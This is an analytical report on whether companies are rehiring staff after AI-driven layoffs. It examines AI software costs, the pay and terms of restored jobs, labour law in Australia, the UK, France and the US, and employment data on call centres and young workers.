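Software costs are harder to predict than wages. In March, Gartner forecast that more than half of customer service organisations would double their technology spending by 2028 "without an equivalent reduction in talent". The added cost depends on how much they spend now. In a department of 100 employees who earn an average of $60,000, doubling a $600,000 technology budget would cost as much as the wages of ten employees, and doubling a $3 million budget would cost as much as the wages of 50.

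If $1 million of the $1.5 million in the example pays for software and the rest for supervision, doubling the software bill would reduce the first-year saving to $2 million before any rehiring. The company would then break even after refilling about 40 jobs instead of 60.

In January, Gartner (2026) also predicted that the cost of generative AI would rise to more than $3 per resolved request by 2030, which is more than many offshore agents cost. It expects data centres to become more expensive, AI companies to stop subsidising their customers, and employers to give AI more complicated work, which uses more computing and needs expensive specialists.

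Even at $3 per request, AI could be much cheaper than American staff. In the earlier example, software settled 900 of 1,000 daily requests and did the work of 70 agents. At $60,000 each, those agents cost $4.2 million a year, or about $13 per request, while the software would cost just under $1 million a year. Gartner's forecast is therefore a stronger argument for sending the work abroad than for keeping it with the original staff.

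Cheaper computing may not prevent AI costs from rising. Angelo (2026), in *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months*, described another Gartner forecast that running highly sophisticated models will cost AI companies 90% less in 2030 than in 2025. But AI agents process far more text per task than simpler tools, and Gartner doubts that AI companies will pass on all of the savings to customers. If the price per unit of text fell by 90% and an agent used 30 times as much text as a simpler tool, each task would cost three times as much.

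Employers can badly underestimate their AI costs. Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, after encouraging staff to use them through a leaderboard that ranked teams by usage. Andrew Macdonald, its chief operating officer, said the link between this use and more useful features for customers "is not there yet". Uber has since limited each employee to $1,500 a month per tool (Willison, 2026, *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*). Reaching that limit on one tool every month would cost $18,000 a year per employee, or 30% of a $60,000 salary.

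Uber's overspending on AI coding tools, which TechSpot mentioned in its article on rehiring, is not evidence that Uber dismissed programmers for AI and then needed them back. It is also weak evidence that the tools were a waste of money because, as Willison pointed out, Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have known how popular coding agents would become.

A company that uses up its annual budget in four months will spend three times that budget over the year if it continues at the same rate. If the software in the example cost three times as much as planned, the first-year saving would fall from $3 million to $1 million, and refilling about 20 of the 100 jobs would use up the remaining $1 million.

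## Who gets the restored jobs, and on what terms?

A restored job often goes to someone other than the person who lost it. The new post may be in another country, require more experience or pay a different wage. Forrester expects much of the work to go to cheaper workers, while Gartner expects that rehiring will often cost employers more. Both could be right about different jobs. In the best pay records available, laid-off employees who returned got a raise of about 5%, but most of those layoffs came before employers began blaming AI.

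### Who fills the jobs?

Employers that restore a job often change it first. Deborah Bottineau, a managing director at Robert Half in Canada, told HRD that many of these jobs now put more emphasis on knowing how to use AI, and that some have a "broader or more strategic scope". Someone who used to answer routine questions may not qualify for a job that involves checking a chatbot's answers and settling complaints. If the employer has also changed the job title, as Gartner expects, the former employee may never notice the vacancy.

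Even workers who return may have to apply like anyone else. Maria Colacurcio, who runs the pay software company Syndio, wrote in Fortune about rehiring a labour economist who had worked there for five years. She laid him off in May 2026, and he returned in August after applying for a newly opened role. In the meantime, several employees she had expected to keep had resigned after the company gave them more responsibility and a quota, so some of Syndio's vacancies may have come from those resignations rather than from the jobs it had cut.

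An employer may also not know whom to ask back. Nita Chhinzer, a management scholar at the University of Guelph, told Canadian HR Reporter that employers consistently inflate performance evaluations, which makes it hard to tell who the strongest staff are. Not every employer can have this difficulty, since high performers in Visier's records returned at more than twice the rate of other staff.

Gartner has been inconsistent about whether it expects the same people to return. Its announcements for 2029 refer to employees, but Gartner's *The Hidden Workforce Costs of AI* predicts that employers will rehire for up to 30% of the "roles displaced by AI". If the forecast is about roles, it could come true even if no former employees get their jobs back.

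### Will the jobs pay more or less?

Forrester's full report, as quoted by ITPro, predicted that more employers would hire low-cost "ghost workers" to do work that AI appears to be doing. Its example was Amazon's checkout-free shopping technology, which Forrester said depended largely on remote workers in India. The example shows that a company can present human work as automation, but not that employers reverse layoffs this way, because these workers were part of Amazon's system and didn't replace staff laid off because of AI.

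Stan wrote that the jobs return at "significantly lower wages" and, in the headline, that employers are paying former staff less to come back. Both claims go further than Forrester's public summary, which predicts only "lower wages", and not for former staff in particular.

Gartner's forecast is about cost, which includes more than pay. In September, Gartner (2026) argued that competition for workers would make recruitment, training and onboarding more expensive. If an employer spends $12,000 to recruit someone at the old salary of $60,000, the job costs 20% more in the first year, but the worker earns no more than before. Gartner called the cost "significantly higher" in September and "higher" in June and October, but gave no amount in any of the three statements.

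Suppose a company dismisses 100 customer service agents who each earned $60,000. It later hires 20 agents abroad at $15,000 each and ten experienced specialists at home at $75,000 each. The jobs abroad pay 75% less than the old ones, as Forrester might expect, and the specialist jobs pay 25% more, as Gartner might expect. The 30 restored jobs pay $35,000 on average, 42% less than before.

The kind of work probably matters most. Agents abroad can take over simple requests fairly easily, but software also handles those best. The harder work left for people needs more skill, which should raise its pay, although skilled agents abroad can do some of it too. A Klarna spokesperson told Hong that the company had begun hiring a "small number" of highly skilled people directly, for complex and sensitive cases. Klarna had outsourced most of its customer service, so a little of that work moved in the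 opposite direction to the one Forrester predicted.

There seem to be no published figures on how many restored jobs have moved abroad or how their pay compares with that of the jobs employers cut.

### What do pay records show?

Visier found that laid-off employees who returned to the same employer got a 5% raise, compared with 2% for colleagues who had stayed. The difference may overstate what the returning employees gained by leaving, because high performers and managers were more likely to return and might have received larger raises anyway.

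Visier used this difference to estimate that rehiring laid-off staff cost the finance industry $19 million in 2024. It assumed that the industry laid off 83,000 people and rehired 7.5% of them, each at 3% more than an average salary of $100,000. The extra pay is only about 0.2% of the wages saved, since the 83,000 people would have earned $8.3 billion a year at the same salary. Visier notes that the estimate leaves out severance, lost productivity and the effect on morale, which may well cost more than the raises.

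The raise is also small compared with the pay the worker has lost. Suppose someone earning $60,000 is out of work for six months, about the average absence in Visier's records, and receives three months' severance, leaving them $15,000 short. Their new salary is only $1,800 a year higher than if they had stayed and received the 2% raise, so recovering the loss would take more than eight years. Unemployment benefits or a temporary job would shorten that time.

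Much higher figures also circulate for returning employees in general, many of whom had presumably left by choice. An older Visier article put the average raise for this group at 20% to 25%, and Fortune (2022) reported 25%. People who already have another job can demand a large raise to come back. Employers were also short of staff, since 4.2 million Americans quit their jobs in June 2022 alone. Some returning employees may also have been away for years, in which case part of the increase would be ordinary wage growth.

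The recruitment firm IQ Partners gives, without a source, a "rehire premium" of 20% to 35% for workers who return to jobs that combine their expertise with supervising AI. In the same list, it says roughly half of the companies that replaced workers with AI are "actively rehiring", which closely resembles Gartner's forecast for 2027 restated as a present fact. The premium is therefore unproven. Even if it were accurate, it would partly reflect the more demanding work, for which a new hire might earn just as much.

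A five-year study of professional services staff in the United States, described by University College Dublin, found that returning employees earned more than before but did not outperform similar colleagues who had never left. They were more satisfied and committed, and spent 60 more hours a year on work such as recruitment and mentoring. The study was not about AI layoffs, and people who were laid off may return with less goodwill than people who chose to leave.

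### What do workers want before they return?

In SHL's survey, 51% of respondents wanted a substantial pay increase before returning to an employer that had replaced them with AI, according to Canadian HR Reporter. 42% wanted a specific guarantee of job security, and 40% wanted clarity about how AI would affect their role. Only 8% would not return under any circumstances. The figures add up to more than 100%, so respondents could evidently choose more than one condition.

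It is unclear whose answers these are. Hong attributes them to "the returnees", but that can't describe the whole group, since some said they would refuse to return under any circumstances. *AI rebounding will cost more* (Tilo, 2026) attributes the 51% to employees whom AI had replaced. If SHL counted only the 16% who reported being replaced and asked back, the percentages come from about 326 people and have a margin of error of about five points. If it counted all 2,036 respondents, most of them were imagining a situation they had never faced, as many of the 326 may have been too.

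Tilo treats the demand for higher pay as support for Gartner's forecast that rehiring will cost more. The support is weak because people may not get the raises they ask for, and SHL didn't define "substantial". Few people would call the 5% in Visier's records substantial. SHL also surveyed only people with jobs, who can more easily demand higher pay than someone who has been out of work for six months.

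People can be reluctant to return and still accept a good enough offer, so the low rate of refusal doesn't mean that most would be happy to go back. SHL executive Lucy Beaumont said in Bussewitz's Associated Press article that many people don't want to return to a company that laid them off, and that their trust in it is very hard to rebuild. Those willing to consider returning ask for more money and want to know how AI might affect their chances of promotion.

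Brooks Holtom, a management professor at Georgetown University, suggested in the same article that workers ask for a one-year renewable contract, with a payment if the employer ends the job early. Such a contract would be easier to enforce than a general promise of job security, though it would protect them for only a year at a time. He also suggested that they propose a more senior role. A former shop employee, for example, could review a chatbot's conversations with customers and recommend improvements.

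Workers can demand more when they are harder to replace. The only clerk who knows how the company's billing system works can ask for much more than an agent whose work someone else could learn in a week.

### Will beginners benefit?

First-time job seekers may benefit less from restored jobs than experienced workers do, as TechSpot warned in June. In Robert Half's survey, 35% of hiring managers were emphasizing experienced staff over entry-level staff, and 49% were prioritizing more strategic roles. These figures cover hiring in general, including by employers that had never cut jobs because of AI, so they do not show who filled the restored jobs.

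Gartner is more hopeful about junior jobs. Its analyst Jan Bansch said in June that AI-driven cuts had particularly affected early-career roles, and that employers might need to rehire for many of them. But employers could restore junior roles and still require more experience than beginners have.

The accounting and consulting firm PwC has found signs of this in job advertisements. According to Fortune (2026), 52% of the new skills that employers asked for in entry-level postings in the occupations most exposed to AI were usually associated with experienced workers, compared with 7% in the least exposed occupations. Openings for these more demanding entry-level jobs have grown by 35% since 2019, while traditional entry-level openings have shrunk by 10%.

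Whether beginners have more or fewer openings overall depends on what share of entry-level openings in 2019 were of the demanding kind. If it was 100 of every 1,000, the total has fallen to 945. If it was half, the total has risen to 1,125. In both cases, someone without the extra skills has 10% fewer openings to apply for. AI can't explain the whole change, because the comparison starts three years before ChatGPT's release.

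Reversing layoffs would not help beginners whom employers never hired. According to a Harvard working paper on 62 million workers, also described in Fortune, junior hiring fell by nearly 8% within six quarters at companies that adopted AI, and layoffs were not the cause. A company that used to hire 50 graduates a year and now hires 46 could restore every job it had cut because of AI and still hire four fewer graduates each year.

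Forrester thinks AI is unlikely to replace workers on a wide scale, and expects it to assist people in 20% of American jobs over five years. But if restored jobs go offshore, as Forrester also predicts, beginners in the countries that lose the work will have fewer jobs in which to start. Robert Half says new employees traditionally learned through tasks such as customer service, data entry, basic analysis and administrative coordination.

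Some large employers are hiring more beginners. A Cognizant executive wrote in a World Economic Forum article (2026) that the information technology company had hired 25,000 graduates in 2025 and expected to hire more in 2026. Cognizant employs most of its staff in India, so many of those graduates probably work there, which would be consistent with Forrester's forecast about offshoring. IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring in the United States but has not disclosed the numbers.

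The World Economic Forum article also mentions reports that employers are passing junior work up to managers and senior staff, who are becoming overworked. If so, some employers may eventually restore junior jobs to relieve their more expensive staff, even if AI keeps improving.

### Does the law give people their jobs back?

France gives dismissed employees a general legal right to priority when their former employer hires again. In Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, an employer does not normally have to offer a former employee the new post, though refilling the job can help the employee challenge the dismissal.

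Under Australia's Fair Work Act 2009, a redundancy is genuine only if the employer no longer needs anyone to do the job because its operational requirements have changed. The employer must also consult as any applicable award or workplace agreement requires, and must redeploy the employee if that is reasonable. Commonwealth Bank conceded that its 45 roles did not meet the definition of redundant, and the dispute ended before anyone had to leave. Employees at other companies may find out too late that their jobs were still needed, because they normally have only 21 days after a dismissal to claim that it was unfair. An employer that refills the job six months later is unlikely to face such a claim.

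The United Kingdom's Employment Rights Act 1996 gives employers more room for error. Under the Act, a redundancy can arise when a business needs, or expects to need, fewer employees for a particular kind of work. A redundancy could therefore still be valid if the employer honestly but wrongly expected AI to take over the work. Tribunals mainly consider what the employer knew at the time, though advertising the same job soon afterwards could suggest that redundancy was not the real reason for the dismissal.

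Under the French Labour Code, employees dismissed for economic reasons can ask for priority in rehiring for one year after their contract ends. The employer must then tell them about any vacancy that suits their qualifications, even if the job title has changed. The right applies to vacancies at the former employer, so it would not normally help if the work had gone to a contractor abroad. The employer must also inform the staff representatives about vacancies. French companies with at least 11 employees must generally have an elected staff committee, which serves as a works council.

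American federal law gives laid-off workers no general right to return, though a union contract may. The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act requires most employers with 100 or more employees to give 60 days' notice of large layoffs, but it does not restrict later hiring. Discrimination law also applies, so an employer that eliminates a 60-year-old's job and soon gives it to a much younger person could face an age discrimination claim.

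Under a revised directive described by Stan, European employers will also have to consult staff before making such decisions or face financial penalties. Consultation could prevent some mistaken cuts, since the people who do the work may know which parts the software can't handle. It would not by itself entitle anyone to return if the employer made the cuts and later reversed them.

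## Are AI job cuts being reversed across the economy, and will reversals last?

Employment data up to mid-2026 show no general reversal of AI job cuts. Call centres around the world were employing fewer people than a year earlier, and young Americans in jobs exposed to AI were falling further behind others of their age. Many employers could still have rehired without this showing in the data, because the restored jobs would be few compared with the number of people in these occupations. Restored jobs seem most likely to last where the work needs experience. They are more at risk where employers brought people back to handle routine requests that 2025 software couldn't.

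### What would a reversal look like in job data?

Even if employers had restored half of the 214,218 AI job cuts that Challenger has counted since 2023, national totals could not show the change. The restored jobs would number about 107,000, less than 0.1% of American wage and salary jobs, and employers lay off or discharge almost 18 times that many people in a single month.

Economists therefore compare occupations by how exposed they are to AI, the approach that Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes. The comparison can't show which new hires fill jobs that employers had cut. If reversals were common, though, exposed occupations would probably start catching up with the rest.

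### Call centres

Customer service is the best place to look, since Gartner's forecasts and several of the best-known cases concern it. According to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, worldwide call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Revelio sells workforce data, which it compiles largely from public career profiles. Of its 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight were lower than a year earlier, and the latest fall was the steepest. If the series begins in March 2009, the latest reading is for June 2026, the month of the reports about rehiring.

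The decline in call centre employment began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, but that timing doesn't prove chatbots caused it. Revelio's comparison with other office work in middle-income countries is more informative. Call centre employment there used to move in line with other office and administrative jobs. After ChatGPT's release, it stalled or fell while other white-collar work kept growing, so a general slump can't explain the difference.

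Revelio could miss some reversals in which employers rehire under new job titles, because it may record them as a loss in one occupation and a gain in another. But in the middle-income countries it studied, only 10.8% of the call centre workers who changed jobs went into customer success, technical support, or software and data. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Few former call centre workers therefore seem to have got retitled jobs, though other people may have.

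Forrester expected much of the work to return offshore. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reported that Philippine outsourcing, a large offshore industry, employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still expanding. That figure covers information technology and other business services as well as call centres, so it can rise while call centre employment worldwide falls.

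Growth abroad doesn't have to come from failed automation either. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily "when language can be traded more seamlessly". Earlier research found that automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%. A company might send calls to Manila because AI helps agents there serve American customers, even if it never used a chatbot for those calls.

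Not every offshore centre has gained. The Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026) reported that Jamaican outsourcing had shrunk by a third in two years, to about 40,000 jobs. The president of the industry association blamed low productivity, a shortage of workers and Hurricane Melissa. The association has an interest in reassuring foreign clients and investors, but the hurricane, at least, is a plausible local cause. If employers were moving a large amount of work from chatbots back to low-wage workers, Jamaica might have been expected to get some of it.

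### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at companies continuously in ADP's records from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over.

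Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three groups grew by about 10%. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs therefore fell by about 19% relative to the other jobs. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

The gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, while a third of employers were supposedly rehiring. These figures use a simpler measure than the 16% gap the researchers reported in 2025, which came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each company.

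The gap arose because employers hired fewer young workers for exposed jobs, not because of layoffs. The rate at which young workers left these jobs, voluntarily or not, fell at least as much as it did in the least exposed jobs. Reversing AI layoffs would therefore do little to close the gap. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention suggestive evidence from California of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs.

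They also caution that their figures don't establish that AI caused the gap. The gap between the most and least exposed occupations halves, from about 18 percentage points to nine, when they compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates. When they also account for interest rates and remote work, it falls to eight points and is no longer statistically significant. Education might explain the gap, or AI might affect occupations with more graduates most because it is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

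Customer service fits the general pattern by age. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) used the same payroll records to show that employment of older customer service representatives had stayed fairly stable or grown since ChatGPT's release, unlike employment of the youngest. Rehiring experienced people would raise employment among older workers without helping the youngest, but employers could also produce this pattern by keeping their experienced staff.

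*Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that France's central bank published in October 2026, uses employers' declarations to the labour ministry. These declarations cover every start and end of a permanent contract across France from January 2019 to March 2026, according to Actu Alt Plus' *L'IA va-t-elle supprimer des emplois ?* (2026). The researchers estimated exposure to AI from the official directory of more than 1,500 occupations. Accountants and secretaries were among the most exposed, and nurses and childminders among the least.

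Permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 had fallen by 28.3% since November 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). The gap was smaller among older workers. These figures measure hiring rather than job losses, and fewer permanent contracts were ending too. Total employment at companies that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere. As in the United States, the main change was that employers offered beginners fewer permanent jobs.

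The Canadian evidence is the least worrying for workers. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a Statistics Canada study, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of how exposed an occupation was to AI. A later study by the agency found little evidence that AI was to blame for young people's difficulty finding work, according to CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026).

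Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* cites another of the agency's findings, that almost 90% of Canadian firms using AI reported no change in employment, and concludes that AI layoffs hardly exist in the country. That may go too far, because a firm that dismissed ten people and later refilled all ten posts would also report no change, so the 90% could include some reversals. The Bank of Canada has found that unemployed people from highly exposed occupations increasingly struggle to find a job. If employers were widely rehiring for that work, finding a job should have become easier for them.

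Each set of data would miss some kinds of reversal:

| Data | Latest month | Restored jobs that the data would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Revelio, call centres worldwide | Probably June 2026 | Jobs under titles that no longer count as call centre work |
| ADP payroll, United States | June 2026 | Part-time, freelance and offshore jobs |
| Hiring declarations, France | March 2026 | Temporary contracts and work given to contractors |
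| Statistics Canada, employment by occupation | December 2025 | Anything restored in 2026 |

Klarna's freelance agents, for example, would be missing from records like ADP's, as would the offshore workers Forrester describes. The data are therefore stronger evidence against a broad return of regular, full-time jobs than against a return of the work through cheaper freelance or offshore labor. None of the data cover the second half of 2026.

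### How employers can rehire while an occupation shrinks

Suppose 100 companies each employ 1,000 customer service agents. Twenty of them lay off 100 agents each because of AI, which removes 2,000 jobs. Ten of those 20 later refill half of the jobs they cut, which brings back 500. Meanwhile, the other 80 companies lay off no one, but each leaves 50 jobs unfilled when people quit, which removes another 4,000.

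In this example, half of the companies that cut jobs have now rehired, as Gartner forecast. Yet the occupation has still lost 5,500 jobs, or 5.5%, close to the fall that Revelio measured. Even if all 20 companies had refilled every job they cut, employment would be down by 4%, because most of the jobs were lost without layoffs. The proportions are realistic, since in Gartner's surveys of customer service leaders, 20% had reduced the number of agents because of AI, and 63% were shrinking their teams gradually as people left.

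New cuts can also outweigh reversals of old ones. If employers had reversed half of the 54,836 AI job cuts announced in 2025, about 27,400 jobs would have come back. In November 2026 alone, employers announced 20,992 new AI job cuts, enough to cancel three quarters of that gain if they carry them all out.

The same employer can reverse some job cuts and make others. A survey that asks whether a company has ever reversed an AI job cut would capture Commonwealth Bank's 45 restored roles but not its much larger cuts in 2026, whatever their cause.

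### Will better AI lead employers to cut again?

The surveys of late 2025 and early 2026 mostly covered cuts that employers made with the AI of 2025 or earlier, and models have improved a great deal since. The 32% rehiring rate for those cuts is therefore a poor guide to rehiring after cuts made in late 2026. Some employers that brought people back may now try cutting those jobs again with better software.

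*Where will call center workers go*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that AI will replace call centre workers. It estimates that a person costs between $2 and $10 per call, while an AI agent will cost pennies. Large American companies such as AT&T and Wells Fargo employ more than 30,000 call centre workers, and investors have put billions of dollars into start-ups that hope to automate such work. The post acknowledges that some well-known companies dismissed workers and soon rehired them, but attributes this mainly to the fact that "the tech isn't there yet". If that is right, the rehired workers will keep their jobs only until the technology is good enough to replace them.

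The cost estimate may be too optimistic. Gartner expects each automated request to cost $3 or more by 2030. At that price, a company that pays $10 for a call would still save up to 70%, but one that pays $2 for a call handled abroad would lose money by automating it. Offshore jobs might then outlast the more expensive ones at home, unless the calls that stay at home are the ones software can't handle.

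The number of restored jobs that better software would remove depends on which requests it leaves for agents. In the earlier example, a company received 1,000 customer requests a day, its software settled 90% of them, and it needed 30 agents for the other 100. If those 100 were equally difficult, a new version that settled half of them would reduce the need to 15 agents. But the software would probably settle the easier ones first. If those 50 took only as long as an average request used to, they would account for 5 of the 30 agents, and the company would still need 25.

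The company could therefore cut between five and 15 of its 30 agents, though growing demand could reduce or eliminate that cut. The LessWrong post rules this out by assuming a fixed "lump of calls to answer", but most customer service leaders in Gartner's 2025 survey were serving more customers.

A second round of cuts might be much harder to detect than the first. An employer that had to apologise for its AI layoffs is unlikely to announce more if it can reduce staff by leaving posts empty. The American and French data suggest that many employers already do this. Where the restored jobs are freelance or outsourced, the employer can offer fewer shifts or let a contract expire, and Challenger would probably not count either as an announced job cut. The surveys would still include the earlier reversal, with no record that it had been undone.

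Some rehired workers may also help make their own jobs unnecessary. Ford's veteran engineers, for example, could do so by improving the company's automated checks, although new car models will presumably bring new kinds of faults.

### What could make the restored jobs last?

Better software removes only one of the reasons employers bring people back. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that how fast AI's effects arrive will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. They expect those capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results can be checked and its performance on open-ended ones.

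In customer service, software can easily check whether it has reset a password or issued the right refund. It is harder to check whether a customer whose wedding dress arrived a week late was treated fairly or will order again. If Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right, jobs that employers restored to handle the second kind of problem should last longer, even as software takes over nearly all of the first.

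Employers' expectations partly support this argument. In early 2026 the Banque de France questioned some 7,000 French firms about generative AI. Two thirds of those with at least 20 employees already used it, mainly in support functions. Genre and Parpais, who reported the results, concluded that the main difficulty now is less adopting AI than using it to make lasting improvements to a firm's organisation and performance. Yet the firms expected AI to moderately reduce employment over the next three years. Slow reorganisation could therefore delay job cuts without preventing them, though forecasts of job cuts have been too high before, as in McKinsey's surveys.

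Customers' trust may take longer to improve than the software's accuracy. Alibaba's customers rated the AI agent lower than human agents even when it had solved their problems, so an employer could lose business by relying on software that works. The LessWrong post, though confident about automation, also acknowledges that consumers strongly prefer dealing with people. That preference could weaken as customers get used to better chatbots. Companies could also start charging customers to talk to a person, and then only the customers who paid would support those jobs.

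The ADP records offer a more direct clue about which jobs last. Besides overall exposure to AI, Brynjolfsson and colleagues examined whether people who use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for an occupation's tasks hand over the whole task or work on it with the model. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell most in occupations where users tend to hand tasks over. For workers over 40, employment grew faster in occupations where users tend to collaborate with the model. Employment of experienced workers also grew faster in occupations that rely on practical, unwritten knowledge.

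This fits what employers have said about restored jobs, which often require experience and involve checking the software's work. Those jobs are probably safer than ones that employers refilled because their chatbots misunderstood simple questions. But the evidence is only a correlation, and how people use AI changes as its abilities change. AI may need much less help from experienced agents in 2028 than it does in 2026.

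### Will AI create more jobs than it eliminates?

On 19 May, Gartner (2026) predicted that from 2028 AI will create more jobs than it eliminates. Its analyst Kaelyn Lowmaster added that AI will also "break down millions of careers" in the process, because it takes over the junior work in which people used to gain experience. Unlike Gartner's forecast of rehiring by 2027, this one concerns new jobs of every kind. It would be correct if AI created 100,000 jobs for electricians and engineers and eliminated 90,000 in call centres, even if no customer service agents were rehired.

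Gartner's forecast also covers only when AI will start creating more jobs than it eliminates, not when it will have made up for earlier losses. Suppose AI eliminates 300,000 more jobs than it creates in each of 2026 and 2027, then creates 100,000 more than it eliminates each year after that. The forecast would come true in 2028, but AI would not make up for the net loss of 600,000 jobs until the end of 2033.

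Gartner published neither its method nor an estimate of how many jobs AI will create or eliminate. The announcement cites a December 2025 survey of 110 human resources leaders, in which 40% said their organisations had eliminated outdated roles and nearly half had redesigned their teams. Neither result measures job creation, and the first, if anything, suggests losses. Forrester, by contrast, forecasts that automation and AI will eliminate 10.4 million jobs by 2030, though its forecast covers only the United States. Gartner's forecast gives people who have lost their jobs to AI little reason to expect to get them back.
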